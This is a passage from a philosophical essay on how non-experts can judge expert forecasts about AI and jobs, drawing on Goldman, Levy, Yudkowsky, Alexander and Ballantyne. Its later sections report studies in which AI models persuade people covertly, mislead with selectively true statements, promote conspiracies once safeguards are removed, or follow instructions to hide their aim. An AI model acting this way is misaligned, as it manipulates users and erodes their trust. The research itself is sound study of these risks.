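An argument can still legitimately persuade the novice in two ways. In *direct argumentative justification*, he sees for himself that the premises are true and support the conclusion. In *indirect argumentative justification*, he draws an inference from how the expert argues. Suppose one expert answers every piece of evidence the other brings up, while the other never answers hers. The novice cannot tell whether her answers are correct, but he can see that she gives them. Goldman calls this *dialectical superiority* and thinks it is some sign, though not a conclusive one, that she knows more. He gives less weight to quick and fluent replies, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce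 those without knowing more.

Only direct justification makes the speaker redundant in the way Yudkowsky described. A listener who relies on dialectical superiority is using the argument as evidence about the speaker. So people who say they judge a forecast by its argument may instead be judging the forecaster by how well the forecaster debates.

### Agreement, motives and track records

A novice can count experts more easily than follow their arguments, but Goldman shows that a higher count is not always stronger evidence. Suppose a novice thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, and two experts each judge such claims correctly 70% of the time. One expert's endorsement raises the probability to 70%, and a second, independent endorsement raises it to 84%. If the second expert merely repeats the first, it stays at 70%. More generally, Goldman proves that the second expert's agreement adds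 nothing if that expert is as likely to follow the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right, even if the second sometimes dissents. The agreement adds support only to the extent that the second expert is more likely to dissent when the first is wrong.

Goldman's examples of agreement that isn't independent are a guru with devoted followers and a rumour that several people have heard from the same source. He would not believe creationists over evolutionary biologists even if the creationists were more numerous. A novice cannot tell from the long list of names under the July 2026 statement on AI how many of the signatories had worked out the risks for themselves. Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement. A university awards a degree when its examiners are satisfied that the candidate has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental, so if the examiners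 are wrong about those, the degree shows that the candidate has learned their mistakes.

Information about an expert's interests is often the easiest to find. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who knows no oncology can use that difference. A bias shared by a whole field, such as a habit of overstating results to attract funding, is harder to detect.

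Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. Novices can check some of an expert's past answers without expertise, because a statement that only experts can judge at one time (esoteric) may be one that anyone can judge at another (exoteric). In 2001 an ordinary person could only guess whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in the street there on the day will know. If someone keeps getting such predictions right, novices can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that this person knows something they don't. They can then also trust people whom proven experts have trained and vouched for, since those people's credentials ultimately rest on successes that anyone could see.

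Goldman admits that the method often fails in practice. A juror, for example, cannot look up the records of the expert witnesses in a trial. Goldman calls his conclusion "a cause for neither elation nor gloom".

### Levy's objection

Neil Levy is more pessimistic in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024). He accepts that Goldman's five kinds of evidence distinguish good experts from bad ones and that people already use this evidence. But he argues that in the disputes where novices most need help, using it well takes expertise.

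Dialectical superiority, or performing better in debate, favours whoever has prepared best, and Levy expects a professional advocate to outshine a genuine scientist who is not a skilled debater. Agreement among scientists is easy to discover, but people who deny human-caused climate change dismiss it as groupthink. To answer them, a novice would have to know how far climate scientists rely on one another's work and how much reliance is healthy, which differs from field to field. Both sides also have experts with credentials. Frederick Seitz, once president of the US National Academy of Sciences, sided with the climate sceptics. Comparing the experts' interests doesn't settle the matter either, since many scientists depend on grants and the sceptics accuse them of chasing money.

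Track records are also hard for a novice to judge. New brake pads that work well show that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the car needed them. On larger questions, experts may never agree on what happened. Some researchers have linked the 2008 recession to more than 250,000 extra deaths from cancer, while others find that deaths from all causes tend to fall in recessions. Levy asks how a novice could use such outcomes to rank experts' predictions if the experts themselves cannot agree on them afterwards.

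Levy concludes that the criteria let people extend trust they already have but cannot create it. A reader who trusts the major universities will trust the professors they appoint, while a viewer who trusts a channel that distrusts those universities will trust the channel's experts instead, and may be checking credentials just as carefully. Levy compares novices who pick a winner in an expert dispute to experts who commit epistemic trespassing, which means passing confident judgment on a question outside their expertise. If a virologist is unreliable about economics, someone with no expertise can hardly do better. He would rather change the signals that reach people, so that reliable sources become more prominent, than teach novices to choose.

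Thomas Grundmann, in a chapter also called *Experts*, shares the doubts about debating skill and adds that laypeople often find true scientific theories completely counterintuitive. But he believes novices can use a simpler test. They should treat members of the scientific community as experts, unless they learn of something like fraud or the exclusion of dissenters, and accept what most of those members agree on. This is sound advice on evolution or vaccines, but it doesn't help with AI and employment, where there is no such agreement.

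### Choosing is easier than answering

Levy's examples may make novices look more helpless than they are, because he draws them from disputes that have lasted for years. As he explains, if a criterion could settle such a dispute, people would already have used it. The criteria may therefore work well in newer disputes, including many about AI, where nobody has yet checked who is paying whom or whose past predictions failed.

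Levy also sets a high standard by asking for criteria that would show that one novice trusts well and another badly. A listener deciding how far to believe a forecast needs less, since a clue that is right somewhat more often than wrong is still useful. The figures on cancer drugs justify some caution about all the sponsored studies, even though a reader can't tell from them which ones the sponsors distorted. Levy could rightly answer that the reader is taking those figures on trust too, but people take nearly everything they know on trust, as Hardwig's physicists show.

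The most important reply to Levy comes from one of his own footnotes, where he grants that choosing between rival answers arguably takes less expertise than producing one, because the person choosing can build on whatever the rivals agree about. He makes little of this because he and Goldman both think novices should mostly assess the experts rather than the issue, but it matters a great deal for the norm of judging forecasts by their arguments. Suppose a forecaster predicts heavy job losses from a survey of employers, and a critic points out that the survey covered only technology companies. A novice who would never have thought to check this can see at once why it matters. Each rival has a motive to find the other's weakest step and explain it in terms outsiders can follow, which turns part of an esoteric argument into an exoteric one.

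This does not help the novice when the rivals disagree about which statistical model to use, and it requires a rival. Without one, the novice can still question the expert. In *On a Razor's Edge*, Walton (2014) recommends this over accepting or rejecting an expert's opinion on trust alone. Patients, for example, should put their doubts about a treatment to the doctor. Walton warns that questioning an expert can look presumptuous, and that clever speakers take advantage of this.

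### One adviser or two

None of these philosophers measures how much a novice gains from hearing both sides. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) measured this for claims about COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific articles and labelled true or false. They gave an answer and said how confident they were, went through three rounds of discussion in which they could ask questions, and then answered again.

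In the debate condition, two copies of GPT-4o, an AI model made by OpenAI, argued for opposite answers. In the other condition a single copy argued for one answer, which was correct about half the time. The advisers had reference sources to cite in both. Each condition had 448 sessions, with these results:

| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Two advisers, all participants | 63.2% | 70.1% |
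| One adviser, all participants | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Two advisers, mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| One adviser, mainstream views | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Two advisers, sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| One adviser, sceptical views | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Participants gained about seven percentage points from hearing both sides and nothing overall from hearing one. The advantage of two advisers over one was large among people with mainstream views, but among sceptics it was under five points, which is small enough to be chance.

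The sessions with one adviser also show that when nobody opposes an argument, people are persuaded more often by true arguments than by false ones, but are still often misled. The advisers had been told which side to take. When the adviser argued against a participant's first answer and was right, participants switched to the correct answer 75% of the time. When the adviser was wrong, participants gave up a correct answer 51% of the time.

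Participants were also too sure of themselves. Rahman and colleagues measured their confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a person states and what turns out to be true. Lower is better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. Participants scored 0.231 after hearing two advisers debate, slightly better than always saying 50%, and 0.335 after hearing a single adviser, which was worse.

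On this evidence, Levy is wrong if he means that novices gain nothing from a dispute between well-prepared speakers. But he worries about a clever advocate facing a clumsy scientist, and the two advisers here were copies of the same model, so they were about equally skilled. The result also gives Huemer some support. Anyone who could have looked up the experts' verdict would have scored close to 100%, because that verdict defined the correct answer. Debate is a poor substitute for an expert consensus and is mainly useful where none exists. Most forecasts about AI and jobs lack such a consensus, but no forecast comes with a checked answer, so we can't measure how much debate improves people's judgments of them.

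Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge while playing people with the same backgrounds and beliefs as the participants. In the best arrangement it was right 78.5% of the time. A novice might therefore do better by asking an AI model to weigh the two sides, but would have to decide how far to trust the model.

### What a famous name does to trained readers

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested whether trained readers judge a paper's argument and disregard the author's name. It used a real finance paper by Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, who also worked on the study. Smith had won the Nobel prize in economics and had about 54,000 citations on Google Scholar, while Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at the same institute. They had not posted the paper online, so reviewers could not identify them by searching for it.

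The editor of a finance journal invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. In the three groups that matter most here, the invitation named nobody. The manuscript then showed Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name, and about a hundred reviewers in each group sent in a report. They recommended the following:

| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
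| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Smith | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |

Reviewers could reasonably give the name some weight, because they cannot check everything in a paper and a laureate's past work is evidence about the care that went into this one. Nobody knows how good the paper really was, so the reviewers who saw Smith's name may even have judged it more accurately. But Inoua and Smith wrote it together, so reviewers who marked it down as Inoua's or up as Smith's were judging it by only one of its authors.

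The reviewers' detailed ratings are more worrying for the moderate version. Smith's name raised the scores on all six questions that Huber and colleagues asked, including whether the figures and tables were appropriate, which reviewers could see for themselves. The name apparently changed how they read the paper, as well as substituting for what they couldn't check. A listener who finds a laureate's argument strong, and then gives it extra weight because of the prize, may be counting the prize twice. Reading the argument before learning who made it avoids this. Journals can arrange that by removing names, but few people come across a forecast without knowing its author, least of all in an interview.

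The experiment used one paper in one field, and the effect may be smaller where the signal of status is weaker. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate research abstracts, and found that the prestige of the author's country or university made little difference. But *The present and future of peer review* describes a computing conference where reviewers who could see names and affiliations were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors and from top universities and companies. An author's personal fame may matter more than their country or university, and the people whose AI forecasts reach the newspapers are usually well known.

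## When does a strong-looking argument mislead?

Reading an argument before learning who made it keeps a famous name from influencing the reader. But the reader also doesn't know what the author wanted people to believe, and that can matter even if every statement in the argument is true. An author who wants people to accept a conclusion can report only the facts that favour it. True evidence selected this way is usually called *filtered evidence*.

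### Three findings out of ten

Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, describes a salesman selling a box that may contain a diamond. The salesman may say only true things, but he can leave things out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, and that boxes with diamonds are more likely to have one. This is real evidence, but a listener who took every such statement at face value could end up believing anything if the salesman had enough signs to choose from.

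Yudkowsky then takes a simpler case, a coin that favours either heads or tails by two to one. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The probability that the coin favours heads "could be almost anything", he says, because it depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

Suppose that ten findings bear on a claim, and a listener initially gives the claim a probability of 0.5. Each finding favours the claim with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. Somebody draws three findings at random, and all three favour the claim. Each one multiplies the odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, so the odds become 3.375 to 1 and the probability rises to 0.77.

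Now suppose that an advocate reads all ten findings and presents three favourable ones. The listener has learned only that at least three of the ten are favourable. That would happen 98.8% of the time if the claim were true and 83.3% of the time if it were false, so the probability rises only to 0.988 ÷ (0.988 + 0.833) = 0.54. Even if these are the same three findings that came up in the random draw, and the listener checks each one and finds no mistake, the listener should believe the claim much less than after the random draw.

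If the advocate has only three supporting findings, the other seven must count against the claim, and its probability falls to 0.16. The same calculation for five and seven supporting findings gives the following results.

| Favourable findings the listener hears | Drawn at random | Picked by an advocate who may have more | All that the advocate could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
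| 5 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

In a comment under his essay, Yudkowsky describes how a listener's confidence should change while an advocate is speaking. It should rise with each point and then drop sharply when the advocate stops, because stopping suggests that there are no more points. In the example it rises from 0.50 to 0.54 and then falls to 0.16. If a presenter ends a news interview after the guest has made three points, the guest hasn't run out of points, so 0.54 is the better figure. If a hundred findings existed instead of ten, three favourable ones would be worth practically nothing, since any advocate could find three. There are far more than a hundred surveys, company announcements and anecdotes about AI and jobs.

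Two speakers can present the same three findings in the same words and deserve different amounts of belief, because one picked the findings at random and the other searched for ones that supported his conclusion. This is a counterexample to the strong version of the norm. The moderate version can handle the case, but only if "what the listener cannot check" includes what the speaker left out. The screening-off equation still holds for a listener who has seen all the evidence, but this listener has seen only part of it, even though he understood everything he heard.

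The obvious remedy for a one-sided argument is to have a second advocate present the findings against the claim, so that the listener sees both sets. Courts work on this theory, and *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* rates two opposed advocates as almost as good as one honest inquirer, at least when there are only two possible answers. Real questions often have more, and a debate between someone who expects mass unemployment and someone who expects none may never cover wages.

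Yudkowsky also warns against using the idea to dismiss any unwelcome argument. People annoyed by an argument usually already know their own side's best evidence, so they learn nothing new when an opponent leaves it out. They still have to deal with the facts the opponent did mention. The discount is meant for people hearing about a question for the first time, from one side.

### What does a vested interest predict?

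The economist Robin Hanson commented under Yudkowsky's essay that we really want to know which filters doctors, lawyers, parents and teachers typically apply. For the heads of AI companies, LeCun cited a vested interest in May 2026. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, he describes it as an interest in "propping up the power of the products they sell", and he calls the idea that AI will erase 20% of jobs "ridiculously stupid".

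Commercial interest plausibly influences an AI chief executive's forecasts, though that doesn't settle whether they are true. A company that sells AI models gains when customers and investors think the models are powerful, so we should expect its chief executive to mention the models' successes more often than their failures. A forecast that AI will replace half of entry-level office staff could also help sell the models, because employers may take it to mean they can cut their wage bill.

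But the same forecast alarms the staff who would have to use the product, and it gives legislators a reason to tax or restrict it. An executive who cared only about sales could promise that AI will make everybody better at their jobs. LeCun himself told Axios roughly that, saying "everyone is going to be a boss" with AI agents to manage. So knowing that someone sells AI helps us predict that they will make large claims about what it can do, but it helps much less in predicting what they will say about unemployment. Warnings of human extinction are an even stranger way to sell a product. They might make it seem impressive, or help to bring in rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't, but few manufacturers in other industries have advertised this way.

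How much a forecast should move a listener depends on how much more likely the speaker would be to make it if it were right than if it were wrong. Suppose a listener thinks a forecast is as likely to be right as wrong, and an executive would make it 90% of the time in either case. Hearing it should then leave the listener's probability at 50%. If the executive would make it 90% of the time if it were right but only 30% of the time if it were wrong, perhaps because a false alarm would hurt the executive, hearing it should raise the probability to 75%. LeCun has to show that executives are closer to the first case, and showing that they have an interest in making the forecast isn't enough.

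His own interests are easier to identify. In the same interview he said that current tools are "still not very good at reasoning". Investors in his company, AMI Labs, presumably hope he is right, because it is building systems meant to overcome the limits he sees in how today's models reason.

Academics have no product to sell, but they need grants and readers, and they have earlier statements to defend. An economist who has spent decades studying past technologies has some reason to hope the past is a good guide to AI, while one who has published an early warning has a reason to keep finding danger. Critics who earn their living from books and newsletters need an audience, which either alarm or reassurance can attract. Bias need not involve money. LeCun told Axios that AI researchers have a long history of expecting machines to overtake people too soon, which seems to reflect enthusiasm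 more than greed.

A speaker's interest is better treated as a reason to look for missing evidence than as a disqualification, since nearly everyone has an interest, including LeCun. The interest also suggests what may be missing. After hearing an AI executive, a listener could ask about the trials that customers abandoned, the tasks the model failed and the firms that bought it and went on hiring. After hearing LeCun, the listener could ask which reasoning tests current models pass. Sometimes the missing evidence comes from inside the same company, as when Anthropic's head of economics reported no significant effect on jobs. If a proper search turns up nothing, the interest is no longer a reason to doubt the argument. If an advocate can show seven favourable findings out of ten, the listener can still put the probability that the claim is true at 0.84 or higher.

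### When ignoring a good argument makes sense

Looking for the missing evidence helps only if the listener can recognise it and weigh it properly. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, doubts that most people can. His essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) begins with a friend's complaint that people lack the basic skill of believing arguments. The friend thought people should accept the conclusion of any valid argument, however odd or inconvenient. Alexander agreed at first, but a few hours later decided that this would be a terrible idea.

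As a young reader, Alexander thought Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which rewrites ancient history, was obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so devastating that he couldn't understand how he had been taken in. The rebuttals to the rebuttals won him back, and this went on for several more rounds. He escaped by reading other cranks. They were almost as gifted as Velikovsky, and each seemed to have an overwhelming case, but their theories contradicted each other. One traced the story of Noah's flood to the loss of Atlantis and another to a shift in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to accept what professors of archaeology say. If someone brings him a brilliant new theory of the Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind.

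Under probability theory, a listener who finds false arguments in some field as convincing as true ones should keep their earlier opinion, because finding an argument convincing is then no evidence that it is true. Such a listener can only guess at an argument's strength, and learns something only from an expert's verdict. Alexander thinks 99% of people would nearly always do better not to take ideas seriously. People who can be talked into anything are easily exploited by politicians, swindlers and smooth-talking partners, and they protect themselves by refusing every belief that sounds weird.

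Alexander acknowledges that this policy has a drawback. He says people who never learn this helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but they are also the only ones who can find out that something basic and unquestioned is wrong and spread the word until others start to consider it. He calls the helplessness a "social safety valve" and is glad that not everybody has it.

Giving up on arguments does more harm when judging AI forecasts than when judging ancient history. Alexander could fall back on archaeologists, who broadly agree, but economists disagree about AI and jobs. Someone who ignores the arguments there is left with whatever sounds normal, which depends on the company they keep. Alexander notes that in some circles the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds weird. Rejecting weird conclusions would protect people from most false alarms about technology, but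 it would also make them reject a true warning of something unprecedented, however good the evidence was.

Alexander found out how gullible he was by reading several persuasive cases that couldn't all be right. Readers can test themselves the same way on AI forecasts. If they read the best case for mass unemployment and the best case against it, and find each convincing in turn, their feeling of conviction is no use on this question. It may work better on a narrower one, such as whether a particular survey supports a forecaster's claim about it. Alexander trusts his own reason on most subjects and stops relying on it only where he knows little and deceptive arguments are common.

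### When machines do the arguing

When Alexander wrote, a gifted crank needed years to build a case like Velikovsky's. An AI model can now write a passable one in seconds. Researchers have run large experiments to measure how persuasive such arguments are.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, recruited 900 people for ten-minute online debates against either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents, human or machine, received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants moved closer to their opponent's view were 81.2% higher than in debates against a person without them, though the margin of error was wide, from 26% to 161%. GPT-4 with these details was more persuasive than the human opponent in 64.4% of the cases where the two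 differed. Without the details, GPT-4's advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

In their *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi and colleagues reported an error in the direct comparison between GPT-4 with the personal details and GPT-4 without them. The corrected difference is no longer statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that AI persuades by exploiting personal data, although many readers took it as proof.

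In a far larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) also found that personal data mattered little. Their experiments covered 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on a 100-point scale of agreement. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of 0.3 points.

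Although people were responding to evidence, the changes that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues rated the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims, and 81% were rated accurate overall. For one version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when its instructions stressed facts and evidence and 78% when they didn't. In the most persuasive set-ups, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate, against 16% on average. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, because instructing a model to make things up produced more falsehoods but no more persuasion. Models that make many claims apparently get more of them wrong without becoming less persuasive.

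Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with expert persuaders, including professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the models moved opinions by 4.6 points more. The canvassers did worse than the debaters.

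The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the models only tied with the debaters, who by then had received eight hours of coaching. Listeners were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners felt that the speaker had lied or made things up.

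### Misleading people with true statements

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), comes closest to testing filtered evidence directly. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The results were much the same with the ordinary GPT-4o. Fact-checking rated about nine in ten of the theories false, so on average the model was no more persuasive when it argued for the truth.

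Then Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate arguments. Its ability to reduce belief hardly changed, while its ability to increase belief fell by about two-thirds, partly because in some conversations it ended up arguing against the theory. That is encouraging, but belief still rose by 4.6 points, even though the fact-checkers rated only 6% of the model's claims as clearly false. Like the advocate who presents three findings out of ten, the model stressed suggestive facts and left out the context. Costello and colleagues call this *paltering*, which means misleading people with true statements, and fact-checking each statement can't catch it.

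They did find two advantages for the truth. Arguments against a theory were more than twice as likely as arguments for it to change a belief by 40 points or more, and when a second conversation corrected the model's false claims, participants ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. The debate experiment on COVID-19 claims also found that people yielded more often to a correct adviser than to a wrong one. But *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found little advantage for true answers to questions in science, logic and probability, except among people who were already confident. Truth probably helps somewhat, but not enough for untrained listeners to follow the norm by relying on their own impressions.

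Jones and colleagues also tested whether people learn which AI advisers to trust. Participants discussed five questions with an adviser. Those who saw the correct answer after each conversation ended up following its advice 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Those who never saw the answers followed the reliable adviser 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48% of the time. Despite having as many conversations, they couldn't tell good advice from bad by its content. People judging a forecast for 2030 also can't see the correct answer until then.

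### How much of this happens outside the laboratory?

These experiments paid people to sit through an argument, which few people do in ordinary life. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot that 3,160 people used for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some of them had a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This policy is a regular payment to everyone, and AI companies' leaders have shown an interest in it as an answer to job losses. The covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation with a chatbot arguing against the participant's view moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment, the covert arguments shifted answers by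 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

The covert version had few chances to work. Even after Velez and colleagues added an economics news story and suggested topics to encourage relevant conversations, 40% of the people in that group never saw the chatbot mention the policy. This is reassuring about secret campaigns, but less so about questions people raise themselves, because someone who asks a chatbot whether AI will take their job has started the kind of conversation in which these systems are persuasive. The models' average effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months after the conversations with debaters and models, though a student might well have chosen a degree in the meantime.

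It also helps to know what the speaker wants. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Some saw a label saying they were talking to an AI, which made no difference because nearly everyone already knew. Others also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its aim. Seeing the instructions cut the shift in opinion from about 13 points to 6.3.

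LeCun's advice to consider the speaker's interests therefore has some experimental support, at least when the interest is spelled out. It is less clear whether halving the effect was the right discount. In the example of the ten findings, the right discount reduced a rise of 27 points to one of 4, but the discount would have been much smaller if the advocate had shown seven findings. The participants knew that the chatbot was taking sides, but not how much it was leaving out.

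### What cheap argument does to the norm

A detailed, well-organised case used to take knowledge and effort, so the existence of one was itself a little evidence for its conclusion. In the earlier worked example, a strong argument existed for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so a listener who saw one could raise the probability of a claim from 0.50 to 0.80. Suppose a machine can now write an equally strong-looking argument for 60% of false claims. A listener who can judge only by appearance should then raise the probability only to 0.57. If the machine can do this for 80% of false claims, a strong-looking argument is no evidence for the claim, and Alexander's policy is correct for that listener.

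Now that machines can easily produce arguments, the gap between people who can check them and people who can't is wider. Nothing changes for a listener who can see whether an argument is strong, since a proof is as good as ever whoever or whatever wrote it. For people who can't check, the strong version of the norm is more dangerous than it was in 2007, because following it means ignoring where an argument came from and judging it by qualities that a machine can supply in any quantity.

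Nobody can check 37 claims during a conversation, but a listener can pick five at random and check them afterwards. If 30% of the claims are false, there is an 83% chance that at least one of the five is false. The listener needs to choose the claims, because a speaker asked for sources will naturally offer the best ones.

Spot checks won't detect paltering. That takes an opponent who argues the other side. Opponents are now easy to find too, since anyone can ask a model for the best case against what they have just read, and the COVID-19 experiment suggests that hearing both sides improves people's judgment by a few points. But the model may be biased. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball. Amodei's company makes Claude, so a person who asks Claude whether Amodei's forecast is sound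 would do well to ask a competitor's model too.

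## Who is qualified to forecast what AI will do to society?

Listeners who can't check an argument, and can't tell how much an advocate has left out, have to ask whether the speaker knows the subject. LeCun said that on AI and jobs, economists know the subject and AI researchers and executives don't. His answer works if the question belongs to economics as rashes belong to dermatology. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne has examined what goes wrong when experts answer questions outside their field, and his account is awkward for both camps.

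### Experts outside their field

The chemist Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes, one for chemistry and one for campaigning against atomic weapons. He later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Medical researchers tested the idea, found no such effects and dismissed him as a crackpot. Pauling accused them of fraud, and the makers of vitamin C tablets paid for his campaign to promote the vitamin.

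In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) uses the title phrase for what Pauling did when he relied on his success in one field to pass judgment in another where he lacked competence. Ballantyne defines a field as a set of questions. An expert in it has enough of the relevant evidence to answer those questions reliably, and enough skill to interpret the evidence well. The definition doesn't require degrees, posts or correct views, so Newton counts as an expert on the physics of his day although many of his views were mistaken.

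A trespasser may lack the other field's evidence, its skills, or both. Ballantyne argues that experts who notice such a gap in themselves have a reason to become less confident, unless they have good grounds for thinking it harmless. The gap doesn't count against the claim itself, just as adding up a bill while half asleep doesn't make the total wrong but should make you trust it less.

Some gaps are harmless. A mechanic who has run a reliable five-minute test on an engine may skip another test that takes hours. But the mechanic knows that the quick test is enough, whereas trespassers who realise that a question needs two fields have reason to doubt that their own is enough. They can offer three defences, and Ballantyne thinks they can rarely justify any of them:

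- The other field has nothing relevant to offer. Ballantyne says this of astrology. It is easy to believe about any unfamiliar field, though, and hard to establish without learning the field.
- The trespasser's own evidence already settles the question. If so, it is odd that informed people are still arguing about it.
- The trespasser's skills carry over to the other field.

He expects most trespassers to rely on their skills carrying over to the new field. The biologist Richard Dawkins, who writes about religion, has suggested that philosophers of religion have no expertise that a scientist would lack. Psychologists have found that skills carry over best between similar settings. Schoolboys who had learned how water bends light took fewer shots than other boys to hit an underwater target at a new depth. But Brazilian children who did sums correctly while selling food in the street often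 got similar sums wrong on paper. When experimenters told pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three-quarters gave a number.

Training in a nearby field still helps. In one study, historians interpreted documents from the American Revolution better than high-school students did, even if they had specialised in other countries. Specialists in American history did better still. The best evidence that skills have carried over is a track record in the new field, which experts who move into one usually don't have. Ballantyne compares them to a classical pianist who says he can play jazz, and suggests we ask him to play some.

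Ballantyne thinks that investigating a question in another field is often fine, and that the mistake is holding a confident view about the answer. An AI researcher who wonders whether AI will replace junior office workers, and looks for evidence, does nothing wrong. But the researcher needs more than knowledge of AI to justify a forecast with a specific percentage and date.

This is advice for speakers, but it also fits the moderate version of the norm. Learning that a speaker is trespassing gives listeners a reason to discount the steps in the argument that they can't check, but no objection to the steps they can.

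### A question with several owners

Ballantyne calls a question *hybridized* when answering it takes evidence or skills from two or more fields. The question of what killed the dinosaurs is hybridized because palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers each hold part of the evidence. Questions can become hybridized. From the 1950s to the 1980s, philosophers treated free will as a matter for analysis and thought experiments, but then neuroscientists and psychologists produced findings that seemed to bear on it. Almost every expert who tries to answer a hybridized question trespasses on another field, and Ballantyne suspects that most important questions are hybridized.

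What AI will do to society is one of them. Suppose someone forecasts that within five years firms will stop hiring junior accountants because AI does the work. At least three groups of experts know something relevant, and each has to take the rest on trust:

| | What they can supply | What their own work doesn't tell them |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | What current models can do, how reliably and at what cost, and how fast that is changing | Whether employers will use the models, and what happens to workers if they do |
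| Labour economists | What happened to jobs and wages when earlier machines took over tasks, and data that may reveal the same thing happening now | What the next few generations of models will be able to do |
| People who study firms and institutions | How long organisations take to change, and how contracts, licences, laws and politics affect the pace | What the models will be able to do, and how changes in one industry affect wages elsewhere |

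Labour economists' data can reveal changes that aren't apparent from the headlines. Brynjolfsson and ADP Research, part of a payroll company, track 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations. According to Fortune (2026), their figures show that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI is shrinking by more than 4% a year, while the labour market as a whole looks calm. An AI researcher who looked only at the unemployment rate would miss this. Other economists dispute such measures, but explaining what might be wrong with them also requires an economist.

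The study of firms explains why a working technology can fail to spread. Acemoglu, who won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, gives an example in a July 2026 essay on AI and work. Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026) is a Chinese translation. The dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking was already 95% accurate in 1997, but consumers gained almost nothing from it over the next twenty years because of company takeovers, products aimed at the wrong customers and compatibility problems. Nobody could have predicted that from tests of its speech recognition.

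In the same essay, Acemoglu expects AI to be able to completely replace less than 5% of work over the next ten years. That is partly a forecast about AI, so on Ballantyne's account an economist who makes it is trespassing as much as an AI researcher who forecasts unemployment.

Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on productivity depends on a similar figure. He puts the gain at about 0.55% over ten years, according to Fortune (2026). He multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI takes over by the average saving on each. If AI takes over just under 5% of tasks and saves about 15% of their cost, productivity rises by roughly 0.7%. He then lowers the result because the experiments that measured the savings used easy, well-defined tasks. The multiplication and the experiments are economics, but the 5% depends on what AI will be able to do, and AI researchers know at least as much about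 that as he does. With 30% of tasks and the same saving, the multiplication would give about 4.5%.

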